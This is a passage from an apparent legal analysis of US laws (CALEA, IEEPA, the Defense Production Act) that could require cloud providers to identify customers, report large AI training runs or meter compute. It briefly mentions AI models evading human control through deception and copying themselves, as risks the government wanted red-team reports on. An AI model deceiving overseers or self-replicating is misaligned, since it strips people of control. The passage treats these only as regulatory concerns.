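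Applying CALEA to cloud providers would also achieve little, because the law would require them to be able to intercept a customer's traffic, but not to meter or stop training runs. A company that trains models in its own data center would be even harder to cover, because the links between its machines look like a private network.

### A security duty that lasted ten months

In 2025 the FCC reversed its position on whether a different part of CALEA, section 105 (section 1004 in the U.S. Code), requires carriers to keep hackers out. Under that section, only a carrier's own employee, acting on lawful authorization, may start an interception "within its switching premises".

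The question arose from intrusions into US communications companies by Salt Typhoon, a hacking group sponsored by the Chinese government. The intrusions became public in September 2024. The FCC's draft order *Protecting the Nation’s Communications Systems from Cybersecurity Threats* (2025) said that the group had breached at least eight companies and had used publicly known weaknesses. *FCC Initiates Rulemaking to Secure Government Wiretap System* (2025), by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, reported that the hackers gained access to wiretap and data requests made under CALEA. Foreign spies had thus benefited from systems that carriers maintained for American investigators, and any capability duty for compute providers would carry the same risk.

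The FCC's chairwoman, Jessica Rosenworcel, circulated a draft response in December, and the FCC adopted it on January 15, 2025, five days before the change of administration. It was a declaratory ruling, in which an agency states what it believes the law already requires. The FCC did not invite public comment, and the ruling took effect immediately. Rosenworcel argued that the existing rules were out of date and the country could not wait (Telecompetitor, *FCC Chair Addresses Cybersecurity, Says CALEA Requires Network Vigilance*, 2024).

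In the ruling, the FCC reasoned that a carrier that may allow only authorized interceptions must prevent all others, whoever carries them out. A carrier was therefore unlikely to comply without basic precautions such as changing default passwords, limiting each employee's access and requiring a second proof of identity at login. A carrier that failed to fix known weaknesses would also appear not to comply. These precautions had to cover the carrier's whole enterprise, because a hacker who enters through an office computer or a supplier can move to the switches. Alongside the ruling, the FCC proposed rules that would have required security plans from a much wider group of companies, including broadcasters and satellite operators.

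Brendan Carr, then a commissioner, dissented, objecting that the ruling imposed undefined duties on every portion of a carrier's network, inside and outside the switching premises. He also said that no intelligence official had encouraged him to vote for the ruling, and that he had been told it would discourage carriers from cooperating.

Five days later President Trump took office, and Carr became chairman. Three trade associations for wireless, cable and broadband companies asked the FCC to reconsider in February, and on November 20, 2025, Carr and Commissioner Olivia Trusty voted to withdraw both the ruling and the proposed rules. In the order the FCC (2025) gave three legal reasons:

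- The FCC can enforce rules that it has adopted under CALEA, but Congress appears to have left enforcement of the statute itself to the courts. In 2006 the FCC had copied CALEA's capability requirements into its own rules so that it could enforce them.
- Section 105 concerns interception within a carrier's switching premises, and the ruling had extended it to the whole enterprise.
- Most courts hold that "interception" means acquiring a communication while it is in transit, whereas the ruling's precautions also protected stored data.

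The argument about switching premises is the most persuasive, because those words are in the statute and the January ruling gave them little effect. The argument about stored data is weaker. A strong password protects calls in transit, and the fact that it also protects stored records does not show that section 105 cannot require it. The legal arguments also do not address the January majority's practical point that a carrier can hardly ensure that nobody misuses its switches if intruders can reach them from the rest of its network.

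The majority also gave policy reasons, which it said would have justified withdrawal on their own. It called the ruling vague and objected that the ruling imposed the same demands on every carrier regardless of size or risk. It preferred cooperation and cited carriers' voluntary commitments to fix weaknesses faster, tighten access and share information about threats. Trusty (2025), in *Statement of Commissioner Olivia Trusty*, agreed that the withdrawal restored a collaborative and legally sound approach.

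Commissioner Anna Gomez answered in her dissent (*Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez*, 2025) that Salt Typhoon had shown how few incentives companies have to fix such weaknesses. She complained that the FCC was "offering nothing" in place of the ruling, according to the trade magazine In Compliance. Senator Maria Cantwell had also objected before the vote, writing in a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee that the FCC was acting after heavy lobbying from the carriers that the hackers had breached.

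Cantwell then asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits and advises for Congress, whether the FCC had followed the Congressional Review Act. That law requires an agency to submit a new rule to Congress before it takes effect, and gives Congress a fast procedure for rejecting it. The FCC argued that the withdrawal was a decision in a particular proceeding, not a rule. The GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act to Order on Reconsideration* (July 2026) concluded that the withdrawal was a rule, because it set out the FCC's policy for all carriers, and that the FCC should have submitted it. This conclusion did not by itself restore the January ruling, but it gave opponents a ground for questioning whether the withdrawal had properly taken effect.

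The duty disappeared in November 2025 because the FCC's membership had changed. The wording of Section 105 had not changed since January, and no court had ruled on its meaning. A carrier that had spent the year rebuilding its security to meet the FCC's ruling would have found that its competitors no longer had to.

The 2005 order also depended on an agency's reading of CALEA, yet it has lasted two decades. The FCC described that reading in its November 2025 order without questioning it, and its *CALEA Renewal Supporting Statement* still lists broadband and VoIP providers among the companies that must file security plans. In 2005 the FCC invited comment before it acted, and it used a clause in which Congress expressly told it to decide which new services to cover. It then wrote the duties into its rules and won in court. A later FCC majority that wanted to free broadband from CALEA would generally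 have to propose a new rule, take comments and defend its reasons, which could take a year or more. CALEA has no comparable clause for services that replace something other than local telephone service.

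## The proposed customer-identification rule for cloud providers under IEEPA

CALEA probably does not cover the processors that cloud companies rent out. IEEPA could, because it applies to foreign interests in property of any kind. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule under IEEPA that would require cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report those who train large AI models.

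### From the cyber emergency to the 2024 proposal

The rule's legal basis starts with the cyber emergency that President Obama declared in Executive Order 13694 in April 2015. The order let the government freeze the property of people behind serious cyberattacks from abroad, but placed no special duties on cloud companies.

On January 19, 2021, the last full day of his first term, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (Trump, 2021). The order describes how foreign hackers rent American servers, then move to others and destroy the evidence before investigators can get records through legal process. It gave Commerce 180 days to propose rules requiring providers to verify foreign customers' identities and allowing the department to restrict accounts linked to hacking. It also delegated to the Secretary of Commerce the IEEPA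 powers needed to carry it out.

Commerce took three years to propose the rule. It asked for general comments in September 2021 and received 21. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed it to also require foreign resellers to verify their customers and providers to report foreign training runs. On January 29, 2024, BIS published a proposal covering both this order and the earlier one, and it accepted comments until April 29. The Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) explains the reasoning behind the proposal, and AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in an archive of AI laws and policies, reproduces the rule's text.

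### Whom the rule would cover

The proposal defines a provider as any "U.S. person" that offers an IaaS product. That includes citizens, permanent residents, entities organized under American law and anyone located in the United States. The products include free trials, virtual machines that share a server, and whole machines rented to one customer. Commerce also counted proxy services and content delivery networks, which keep copies of web pages close to users, but not domain name registration. It rejected an exemption for small providers because hackers could rent from them.

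American companies that resell another provider's computing would also count as providers, although they could adopt that provider's identification program. A foreign reseller is a foreign person that opens an account with an American provider to resell some or all of the computing. It would have duties only through the American provider, which would have to enforce them by contract.

Commerce said that a foreign subsidiary of an American provider would not be a provider. But if the subsidiary sold computing obtained through an account with its parent, it would seem to be a foreign reseller. A company that trains its own models in its own data center has no customer to identify, so the rule would not apply to it.

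### The identification program

Each provider would have to write and follow a customer identification program suited to its size, products and risks. The provider would have to use the program to determine whether each applicant, and each of the applicant's beneficial owners, is a U.S. person. A beneficial owner is an individual who exercises substantial control over the customer or owns at least 25 percent of it. A foreigner could not avoid the checks by setting up a Delaware company, because the company would be a U.S. person but its owner would not.

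The provider would have to collect each foreign customer's name, address, means of payment, e-mail address and telephone number, and the IP addresses from which the customer uses the account. Trump's order also listed national identification numbers, but Commerce left them out as unduly burdensome. The provider would have to verify the customer's identity before opening the account, using documents, other methods or both. Its program would have to set out when it will refuse an account, restrict one while checks continue, or close one if they fail. The provider would have to keep the records for at least two years after the customer closes or last uses the account.

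Foreign resellers would need similar programs, and the American provider would have to send Commerce a copy of a reseller's program within ten days of a request. If the provider knew that a reseller had not fixed a problem with its program, it would have to end the relationship within 30 days.

Every year the provider would certify its program to Commerce. The provider would describe the tools it uses to verify identities and to detect malicious activity and training runs that could produce a model of concern. It would also list its foreign resellers and say how many foreign accounts it had not verified and when it would shut them down. Commerce could inspect the program, request an audit and recommend improvements. If a provider ignored a recommendation, Commerce could count that against it when deciding which companies to examine more closely.

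A provider could instead seek an exemption by setting up a program to deter abuse. It would have to identify warning signs of malicious activity, detect them in its customers' accounts and respond, for example by suspending an account. Commerce would also consider whether the provider took part in an industry consortium on detecting abuse and whether it voluntarily helped investigators. An exempt provider would not need an identification program but would still have to report training runs. Running the abuse program would be closer to a capability duty than checking and recording identities, because the provider would need working tools to find and stop abuse.

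### Restricting a customer or a country

The proposal would let the Secretary of Commerce order "special measures" against foreign customers. The Secretary could forbid providers from giving a foreign person an account, or set conditions on it, if that person had repeatedly used American cloud services for malicious cyber activity or repeatedly offered them to people who did. The Secretary could do the same to all customers in a foreign country if a significant number of people there used or sold the services for such activity.

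The Secretary would first consult other departments, including State, Defense and Justice, and weigh the harm to legitimate business and to American providers' competitiveness. A measure would last at most 365 days unless the Secretary published an extension.

Commerce was inconsistent about how quickly a measure would bind providers. Its explanation of the rule said that a measure would take effect 30 days after publication. Under the text of the rule, the Secretary would impose the measure immediately, but providers would have at least 180 days before they must act on it. Trump's order also contains a 180-day delay, but that delay runs from the date of the final regulations, so the drafters probably attached it to the wrong event. A ban that started six months later would do little to stop hackers who can change servers quickly.

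### Reporting a training run

A provider would have to report when it knew of a transaction with a foreign person that resulted, or could result, in the training of a large AI model with potential for malicious cyber activity. This duty would apply even if the customer had no malicious purpose. The proposal contains no threshold for such a model because Commerce planned to publish the technical conditions separately. Biden's order had set a provisional threshold of 10^26 operations.

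Commerce gave examples of transactions that would count. A foreign company might sign an agreement to train a qualifying model on an American provider's machines. An American company might invest in a foreign developer by giving it computing credits, with reason to believe the developer would use them to train such a model. Or a provider might begin training a smaller model for a foreign client and realize partway through that the model would meet the conditions.

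The provider would have 15 days to report after the transaction or after learning of it. A foreign reseller would have the same 15 days to report to the American provider, which would have to pass the report to Commerce within 30 days of the transaction. Besides the customer's identity and payment details, the report would cover:

- the estimated number of operations and the expected start and finish dates;
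- training practices, including the main type of AI chip;
- how the developer protects the trained model's weights, the numbers that determine its outputs;
- security incidents in the previous four years that exposed weights or source code.

A customer normally signs a contract before it starts training, so Commerce would often learn of a run near its start. In the example of the model that grows partway through, Commerce might learn of it too late. A cluster at the size threshold in Biden's order could in theory finish a run of 10^26 operations before the 15 days were up. The customer also would not have to wait for Commerce to respond before training.

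The reporting duty depends on what the provider knows. Commerce defined knowledge to include awareness that something is highly probable, and said it could infer that awareness if a provider consciously disregarded facts or willfully avoided them. A provider therefore could not safely stop looking at its own usage data, and the yearly certification would reveal whether it had any means of detecting training runs. The rule implies a capability duty, but does not define it or set a standard for how accurate those means must be.

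IEEPA supplies the penalties, which are much heavier than CALEA's. The maximum civil penalty is the greater of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, and twice the value of the transaction. If a foreign customer rented 20,000 chips for 90 days at $2 per chip-hour, the rental would cost $86.4 million and the maximum civil penalty for failing to report it would be $172.8 million. Willful violations could also bring a criminal fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison.

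### Costs and objections

Commerce estimated the rule's total cost at between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide mainly because the department did not know how many companies resell cloud computing. The low estimate assumes the rule would affect about 25 providers. The high estimate adds all 1,812 telecommunications resellers that the Census Bureau counted in 2020, most of which probably do not sell IaaS.

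The department calculated these costs from the working hours of managers and lawyers. It allowed 20 minutes to identify, verify and record a customer, 20 minutes to report a training run, and 8 to 24 hours for a yearly certification. It included no separate cost for software to detect training runs, although detection would probably require more new engineering than any other part of the rule. It also lacked the data to put a dollar value on the benefits.

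Commerce summarized objections from the 21 comments of 2021, which came before anyone had proposed the AI reports. Some commenters argued that identity checks would fail because skilled hackers would get around them. Most expected the rule to burden providers, and some feared that the threat of special measures would drive foreign customers to foreign cloud companies. Others wanted a narrow definition that excluded companies selling finished software or development platforms over the internet. Commenters also raised possible conflicts with European and Californian privacy law. A few argued instead that exemptions would defeat the purpose of Trump's order.

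The argument about evasion is strongest for the small, short-lived accounts that hackers use, which may take only a stolen identity and a prepaid card to open. It is weaker for AI training, because a customer that wants thousands of chips for months usually has to negotiate a contract and pay very large bills, which would make a false identity much harder to sustain. Such a customer could still use a front company with American owners or divide the work among several providers.

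Two days after Trump signed his order, the law firm Wiley warned in *A Final Trump EO Would Regulate Cloud, Software and Remote Computing Services* (2021) that the order could expand the government's ability to monitor and track users of internet services.

### What the statute permits

IEEPA's main grant of power, section 1702 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, lets a president "investigate", "regulate", "direct and compel" or "prohibit" the use of, and dealings in, "property in which any foreign country or a national thereof has any interest".

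A foreign customer's cloud account very likely qualifies as property in which a foreign national has an interest. The customer has a contractual right to use the machines and usually owns the data on them, and the Treasury's sanctions regulations have long treated contracts and services as property. IEEPA also lets the president block a transaction during an investigation, so in principle Commerce could freeze a foreign customer's account before it had proved anything. A provider that closed an account in good faith under such an order would be protected from a lawsuit by the customer.

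IEEPA does not mention a duty to build anything, but it allows a president to act through licenses. Commerce could therefore try to prohibit large compute rentals to foreigners and then license providers that maintained a working way to meter customers' use and cut it off. A court would have to decide whether the power to "regulate" covers such a condition. The Supreme Court considered the limits of that word for tariffs in *Learning Resources v. Trump*.

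Recordkeeping and reporting duties have firmer statutory support. Section 1702(a)(2) lets the president require "any person" to keep full records of a covered transaction and report on it under oath, "either before, during, or after" its completion. Commerce could therefore demand a report on a foreign customer's training run before the run begins.

The section also denies the president authority to regulate or prohibit certain activities, even indirectly, including personal communication that transfers nothing of value. A company's training run is plainly outside this exception, but an individual abroad who rents a small server for private e-mail has a better claim to it. A ban on all accounts from one country would affect many such people. The government could respond that the rented computing is something of value.

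Another exception protects the import and export of "information or informational materials" in any format. A trained model is a file of numbers, so a foreign customer could argue that its training data and finished model are information, and that closing its account indirectly stops it from exporting them. The government would reply that it was regulating the rental of machines and that the customer could move its files by other means. The statute's examples, such as films, photographs, artworks and news feeds, are mostly works that people read, watch or listen to, which slightly helps the government, but Congress said the list was not complete. The exception also excludes some export-controlled information. Identity checks and reports are easier to defend than a ban because customers can still import and export the information.

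### Checking Americans to find foreigners

A provider cannot tell which applicants are foreign without asking all of them. The rule would require reasonable diligence even when an applicant claims to be American, since a foreign hacker could otherwise avoid the rule by lying. Once the provider establishes that a customer and all its beneficial owners are U.S. persons, the rest of the rule would no longer apply to that account.

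Commerce's explanation of the proposed rule conflicts with the rule's text on how much information Americans would have to provide. In the explanation, Commerce said providers would collect the full list of details from every prospective customer but verify only foreign customers' details. The text requires the full list only from foreign customers and lets each provider decide what information it needs to determine whether a customer is American. Commerce asked for comments on whether providers should have to delete Americans' data securely afterward, but the proposed text doesn't require it.

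An American customer could object that IEEPA gives Commerce no power over the account because no foreigner has an interest in it. The government's best answer is section 1702(a)(2), which lets it require records and reports that are "otherwise necessary to enforce" its powers over foreign property. The government could add that the duty falls on the provider, as a condition of serving foreigners, and that American banks already screen all their customers to find the few under sanctions.

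The government would probably win that argument if the identity check only separated foreign customers from American ones. The "otherwise necessary" clause supports the foreign-property power but cannot replace it. If Commerce required providers to keep long-term records of Americans' cloud use or report Americans' training runs, it would no longer be enforcing a rule about foreigners, and IEEPA would give it little support.

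### How an emergency continues and ends

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 sets the procedure for all such declarations. An emergency lapses on its anniversary unless the president publishes a notice continuing it and sends the notice to Congress during the preceding 90 days. The president can end it at any time. Congress can end it by joint resolution, but the president can veto the resolution, and overriding the veto requires a two-thirds vote in both houses. While using IEEPA, the president must report to Congress every six months.

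The cyber emergency is now more than eleven years old, and its renewal has become routine. Trump continued it for a year beyond April 1, 2026, in a notice dated March 24, *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (Federal Register, 2026). It will still be in force in December 2026 unless he or Congress ends it early.

When an emergency ends, the powers that depend on it generally end too, although the government can still punish earlier violations. Section 1706 of the U.S. Code allows a president to keep some existing prohibitions on foreign property if claims involving the foreign country or its nationals make this necessary. This exception would not preserve a general program of customer checks.

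Under 50 U.S.C. § 1701, a president may use IEEPA powers only against the threat he has declared, and a new threat needs a new declaration. The 2015 emergency covers AI models that could help hackers, but not obviously models whose main danger is that they could help someone make a biological weapon. A president could declare a separate emergency about such models, but would have to explain to Congress why they posed an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that came at least substantially from abroad.

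### Which parts still have an order behind them

AGORA lists the rule as proposed but not finalized, so it does not bind any provider. Trump's March 2026 notice shows which of the orders behind the rule are still in effect.

| Order | What it contributed | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 13694 (Obama, 2015) | The declared cyber emergency | In force, continued to April 1, 2027 |
| 13984 (Trump, 2021) | Identity checks, records and special measures | In force |
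| 14110 (Biden, 2023) | Checks by foreign resellers and reports of training runs | Revoked on January 20, 2025 |

Commerce could still finalize the identity checks and special measures under Trump's 2021 order. It might want new public comments first, since the record dates from 2024. It could also reasonably argue for keeping the duties on foreign resellers, because the order identified resellers as part of the problem and directed Commerce to set standards for verifying any foreign "lessee or sub-lessee".

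The training reports are harder to defend legally. Only Biden's order called for them, and Trump's order concerns people who use American servers for malicious activity, not developers whose models someone might later misuse. Commerce's 2024 proposal listed IEEPA, the National Emergencies Act and Trump's 2021 order as the legal authority for its regulations, but left out Biden's order. Commerce may have believed that Trump's order was broad enough, or it may have left out Biden's by mistake. A president who wanted the reports could remove the doubt by issuing a new order under the same emergency.

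### The test duties under IEEPA

Of the three test duties, customer identification has the strongest legal basis. IEEPA supports it for foreign customers, and an order still in force calls for it, so Commerce only needs to finish the rule. A 2026 export rule also includes customer checks, but it relies on a different statute. For American customers, IEEPA supports very little beyond checking whether they are American.

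IEEPA would also support requiring cloud providers to report foreign customers' large training runs, but no current order requires these reports, and Commerce never set the reporting threshold. IEEPA does not cover American customers' runs unless a foreigner has an interest in them.

IEEPA gives the government more power to stop a foreign customer's workload than the proposal would use. Under the statute, Commerce could block the account of a foreign customer connected with the declared threat, and providers can already close accounts. The proposal's special measures also apply to whole accounts, by barring a person or a country from having them. They would not require a provider to be able to find and halt one training run while leaving the customer's other work alone. IEEPA provides no general power to stop an American customer's workload, even if the model is dangerous.

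A final rule would be only moderately durable, because any president could revoke the 2021 order or let the cyber emergency lapse without a vote in Congress. But presidents of both parties have renewed the emergency, so the yearly deadline has mattered less than it might seem to.

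## Reporting of training runs and clusters under the Defense Production Act

IEEPA gives the government very little authority over an American company training a model in an American data center. The DPA requires neither a foreign interest nor a declared emergency, so President Biden used it in Executive Order 14110 to demand reports from developers and from the owners of large computing clusters.

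Congress passed the DPA in September 1950 to help the Truman administration meet the industrial demands of the Korean War. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025), three of the act's seven original titles remain. Title I lets the president put defense contracts ahead of a company's other work. Title III lets the president offer loans, purchases and other financial help to companies that expand production. Title VII contains general provisions, including section 705, which lets the president demand information from companies.

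### The reports Biden ordered

Biden told Commerce to require reports from any company that was developing, or showed an intent to develop, a potential "dual-use foundation model". The White House defined this as a model trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make biological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities automatically, and evading human control through deception.

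Developers had to report their current and planned training, who owned and possessed the finished model's weights, and the physical and cyber defenses protecting the training and the weights. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology issued guidance on such tests, developers had to report any tests they had already run on biological weapons, software exploits, influence over real or virtual events, and the model's ability to copy itself.

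The cluster owner's report was much shorter and covered only the cluster's location and computing power. Filing it was a compute provider's main direct duty under the DPA, since the developer reported the training run.

Biden set interim thresholds for both duties and told Commerce to update them regularly. The threshold was 10^26 operations for most models and 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. The duty extended to planned training, but the interim wording applied to a model that "was trained" above the threshold. A company could therefore have argued that it had nothing to report until a run had passed the threshold.

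### How many chips make a reportable cluster

The cluster threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. Nvidia's H100, a leading chip for training large models when Biden signed the order, performs about 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so about 101,000 H100s would reach the threshold. The chip is twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, which is less precise, so about 50,500 would reach it at that precision.

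Nvidia also advertises a further doubling of speed through sparsity, a technique that lets the chip skip some calculations involving zeros. Counting that speed would reduce the number of chips needed to about 25,300. Biden's order did not specify which speed to use. For training, "theoretical maximum" probably most naturally means the 8-bit speed without sparsity, but the owner of 60,000 H100s could have argued for the 16-bit speed and reported nothing.

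The choice of arithmetic also affects which training runs must be reported. Suppose a developer rents 20,000 H100s for 90 days and uses them at 40 percent of their maximum speed. In 16-bit arithmetic, the run completes about 6 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold for a training run. In 8-bit arithmetic, it completes about 1.2 × 10^26, so the developer must report it. The provider would not have to report the cluster in either case.

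### From the first surveys to a quarterly rule

On January 29, 2024, the White House announced that Commerce had used the DPA to compel developers of the most powerful AI systems to report information, including safety test results. BIS, which ran the collection, treated it as a pilot. On September 11, 2024, BIS proposed adding a permanent rule to the same part of its regulations as its industrial surveys.

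| | Executive Order 14110, interim terms | BIS proposal, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Biological model | More than 10^23 operations | No separate threshold |
| Cluster speed | Theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20, without sparsity |
| Cluster network | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
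| Timing | Ongoing | Quarterly, including plans for the next six months |

The higher network speed would have excluded clusters built with older equipment, which is poorly suited to training the largest models. BIS also resolved the question about planned training by requiring companies to notify it of any covered activity they expected to begin within six months.

After receiving a notice, BIS would have sent the company questions, which it would have had to answer within 30 days. The questions would have covered the subjects in Biden's order and anything else relevant to a model's safety and reliability or to national security. A company that had reported once would have had to confirm for the next seven quarters that it had nothing new to report. BIS expected the rule to apply to no more than about 15 companies at first.

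BIS accepted comments until October 11, 2024. It had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked the underlying order in January 2025, so the quarterly reporting duty never took effect.

### Section 705 and the industrial survey

Section 705, codified at 50 U.S.C. 4555, authorizes the president to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". He can also require people to submit reports and keep records, and can inspect their books and property. The president decides what information he needs, but it must serve "the enforcement or the administration" of the DPA (quoted in Congressional Research Service, *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, 2026). Congress added that the power includes gathering information for studies of how well American industry can support national defense.

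BIS has mostly used section 705 for those studies. It chooses an industry and sends manufacturers and suppliers a questionnaire with a deadline. The questions typically cover output, suppliers, workforce, investment and dependence on foreign parts. BIS then combines the answers into an assessment. In January 2024, it began a survey of how American companies obtain older types of semiconductors and how much they rely on Chinese ones. In November 2026, the Pentagon and BIS announced a similar study, in which they will survey roughly 500 manufacturing entities about what is holding back 3D printing in the defense industry, according to Newsroom America.

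Willfully refusing to answer is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a company that can afford 50,000 H100s, but the prospect of prison may worry its executives. The government can also ask a federal court to enforce a subpoena. Officials must generally keep the answers confidential if the company asks.

BIS did not need Biden's order to conduct a survey. President Obama delegated the relevant powers to Commerce in Executive Order 13603 in 2012, and that order remains in effect. BIS could send AI companies another questionnaire without a new instruction from the president.

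### Can the government demand regular reports on safety tests?

BIS argued that advanced AI models were becoming part of the defense industrial base because military contractors would build them into equipment and use them to write software. In its view, the government needed to know how many companies could produce such models, and whether the models were reliable and secure against theft or sabotage, to decide whether to encourage more production. On this view, a red-team result is information about the quality of a defense supply.

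The wording of section 705 helps the government. It applies to "any person", gives the president broad discretion, and lets him require reports by regulation, which suggests that he can issue a general rule as well as a single questionnaire. The DPA also defines national defense to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure, so the government can plausibly claim an interest in whether a model could help someone attack a power grid.

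The Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University, and the National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes and smaller government, objected to this use of the DPA. The legal argument against it is that the words "enforcement or the administration" require the information to serve something the DPA authorizes, such as placing priority orders or subsidizing production. On this reading, officials who want test results to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release are doing the work of a safety regulator, which Congress did not create in the DPA.

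Critics can also point to the limits in section 705. The president must ensure that officials define the scope and purpose of an inquiry before it starts and that no other agency already has adequate data. Those conditions suit a time-limited inquiry, while a quarterly report with open-ended questions and no final date looks more like permanent supervision. Companies could also raise constitutional objections to compelled reports.

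The government's case is strongest for the cluster reports. The number, location and speed of the country's largest computers are facts about industrial capacity, and BIS could have asked about them in a survey decades ago. The case is also fairly strong for questions about protecting model weights, because a stolen model weakens the country's advantage and a sabotaged one may fail its military users.

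Reports on safety tests are harder to justify. A military buyer has good reason to ask whether a model gives reliable answers, but a finding that the model helps a novice make a pathogen matters chiefly because of what the public might do with the model. The Act's broad definition of national defense may support a single survey on the subject, but it gives weaker support to a permanent rule, particularly if the government has no plan to buy, subsidize or allocate the models.

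### Why a report is not a capability

Suppose BIS ordered a cloud provider to report every customer whose training run exceeded 10^26 operations. The provider could calculate an upper limit on each customer's operations from its billing records, but those records might not show whether the customer was training one large model, training several smaller ones or running a finished model for its users. Without a tool to distinguish these uses, the provider could truthfully answer that it did not know.

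Section 705 lets the government punish a person who withholds information, but a cloud provider cannot withhold information it does not have. The government's best response is that section 705 also lets it require companies to keep records. It could probably require a provider to log each customer's chip-hours and retain the logs, even if the provider would otherwise delete them.

A duty to install software that distinguishes training from other work would go further. The government could argue that the software is a means of keeping accurate records, and a court might accept that if the software were cheap and recorded only what the provider's machines already measured. That argument does not work for a cut-off switch, which stops work and produces no information to report.

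Biden's order had the same problem with developers. Under the interim terms, a company had to report the relevant red-team tests "that the company has conducted". A company that had conducted none would have had little to report, and a company worried about disclosure had a reason to test less. To prevent this, the government would have to order companies to perform tests, but section 705 does not clearly allow that. It lets the president take testimony and inspect property but does not mention ordering a company to produce new information about its product.

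### Could Title I do more?

Title I authorizes orders to companies rather than requests for information. Under section 101, the president can require a company to accept a contract for national defense and perform it before its other work. He can also allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on conditions he considers necessary or appropriate. The government used Title I during the COVID-19 pandemic to obtain vaccines and allocate scarce medical supplies.

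In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to invoke the DPA against Anthropic or designate it a supply-chain risk unless it let the military use its Claude models for any lawful purpose. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until February 27 to agree. Anthropic already supplied Claude to the military but would not allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the two threats contradictory, because the designation would treat the company as a danger while invoking the DPA would treat Claude as essential to national security.

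Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth said he would make the supply-chain designation. The government did not invoke the DPA, and the designation, over which Anthropic later sued, relied on procurement laws, so the dispute left open what Title I allows.

Under Title I, the Pentagon could have ordered Anthropic to supply its existing model without the contractual limits on its use. The government would have argued that the company already made the product and that a power to compel "acceptance and performance" of a contract includes the power to set its terms. Anthropic could have answered that Title I governs which orders a company fills first but does not let a buyer rewrite the terms the company offers every customer.

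The Pentagon would have had a much weaker legal case if it had instead ordered Anthropic to retrain Claude to stop refusing certain tasks. Section 101 lets the president impose a contract on a person "he finds to be capable" of performing it, and Commerce's rules for priority orders generally let a supplier reject an order for an item it does not supply or a service it does not perform. A retrained model is arguably a new product. Apple made a similar distinction in 2016 between using a tool it already had and writing new software.

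The same words limit what Title I could require of a compute provider. The government could order 20,000 chips for a defense project and make the provider serve that project first, even if that meant interrupting a commercial customer's training run. Section 707 would protect the provider from the customer's claim for damages. But the power exists to meet a defense need for the chips, so an official who ordered them only to stop a dangerous run would be using the law as a pretext. The customer could also move its work to another provider.

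To require meters or cut-off switches across the industry, the government would probably have to use the allocation power. It could allocate advanced computing by letting providers rent out large clusters only if they installed the controls. But before the government can control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that defense needs cannot otherwise be met without appreciable hardship in that market. A shortage of AI chips might support those findings for a time, but they would be hard to sustain for a permanent safety rule because the justification would weaken as manufacturers produced more chips.

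Two other parts of the DPA depend on cooperation and would not bind a provider that declined. Under Title III, the government could pay a willing provider to develop metering tools if it found them essential to national defense. Under section 708, companies can make voluntary agreements with the government and receive some protection from antitrust law, which might help providers adopt a common method of detecting large training runs.

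### An act that keeps expiring

Congress has attached an expiry date to most of the DPA since 1950 and has reauthorized parts of it at least 53 times. In 2018 it extended the act until September 30, 2025, then let it lapse for about six weeks during the government shutdown that began the next day. President Trump signed an extension on November 12 (Congressional Research Service, *Overview of Continuing Appropriations for FY2026 (Division A of P.L. 119-37)*, 2025), but it ran only until January 30, 2026.

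Congress next moved the DPA's expiration date from January 30 to September 30, 2026. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reported that the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, also due to expire on January 30, lapsed again before Congress renewed it. The Congressional Research Service counts at least two DPA lapses in the past 40 years, one of about ten months in 1990 and 1991 and one in 2025, and lists none since.

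The Defense Production Act's current expiry date is December 11, 2026. Congress set it in one sentence of a temporary spending law. The sentence appeared in an August 2 draft, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), and the Congressional Record (2026) printed it unchanged when the House took up the bill on September 1. Trump signed the bill the next day, according to the National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026).

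Government funding runs out on the same date. In Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026), lawyers at Holland & Knight expected Congress to pass a broad year-end package, another short extension into early 2027, or a mix of the two, and thought a partial shutdown possible. The annual defense bill could also carry a DPA extension, as it did in 2018.

A lapse of the DPA would not clearly end the power to collect information. Section 705 applies while the act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter", but the expiry clause ends all of Title VII except three named sections, which do not include section 705. During a lapse, a company could cite the expiry clause to refuse a survey, and the government could cite the two-year extension in response. The government has the better argument, because the two-year period would otherwise have no purpose. Starting a new reporting program during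 a lapse would still be awkward, since the reports must help to administer the expired act.

Section 707, which protects companies that obey DPA orders, and Section 708, which provides for voluntary agreements, do not expire. Both would remain in force even if the main powers to issue orders lapsed.

### What H.R. 7688 would change

The DPA Modernization Act of 2026, H.R. 7688, would extend the expiring powers until September 30, 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41–0 on April 15, 2026. By mid-August nobody had introduced a companion bill in the Senate.

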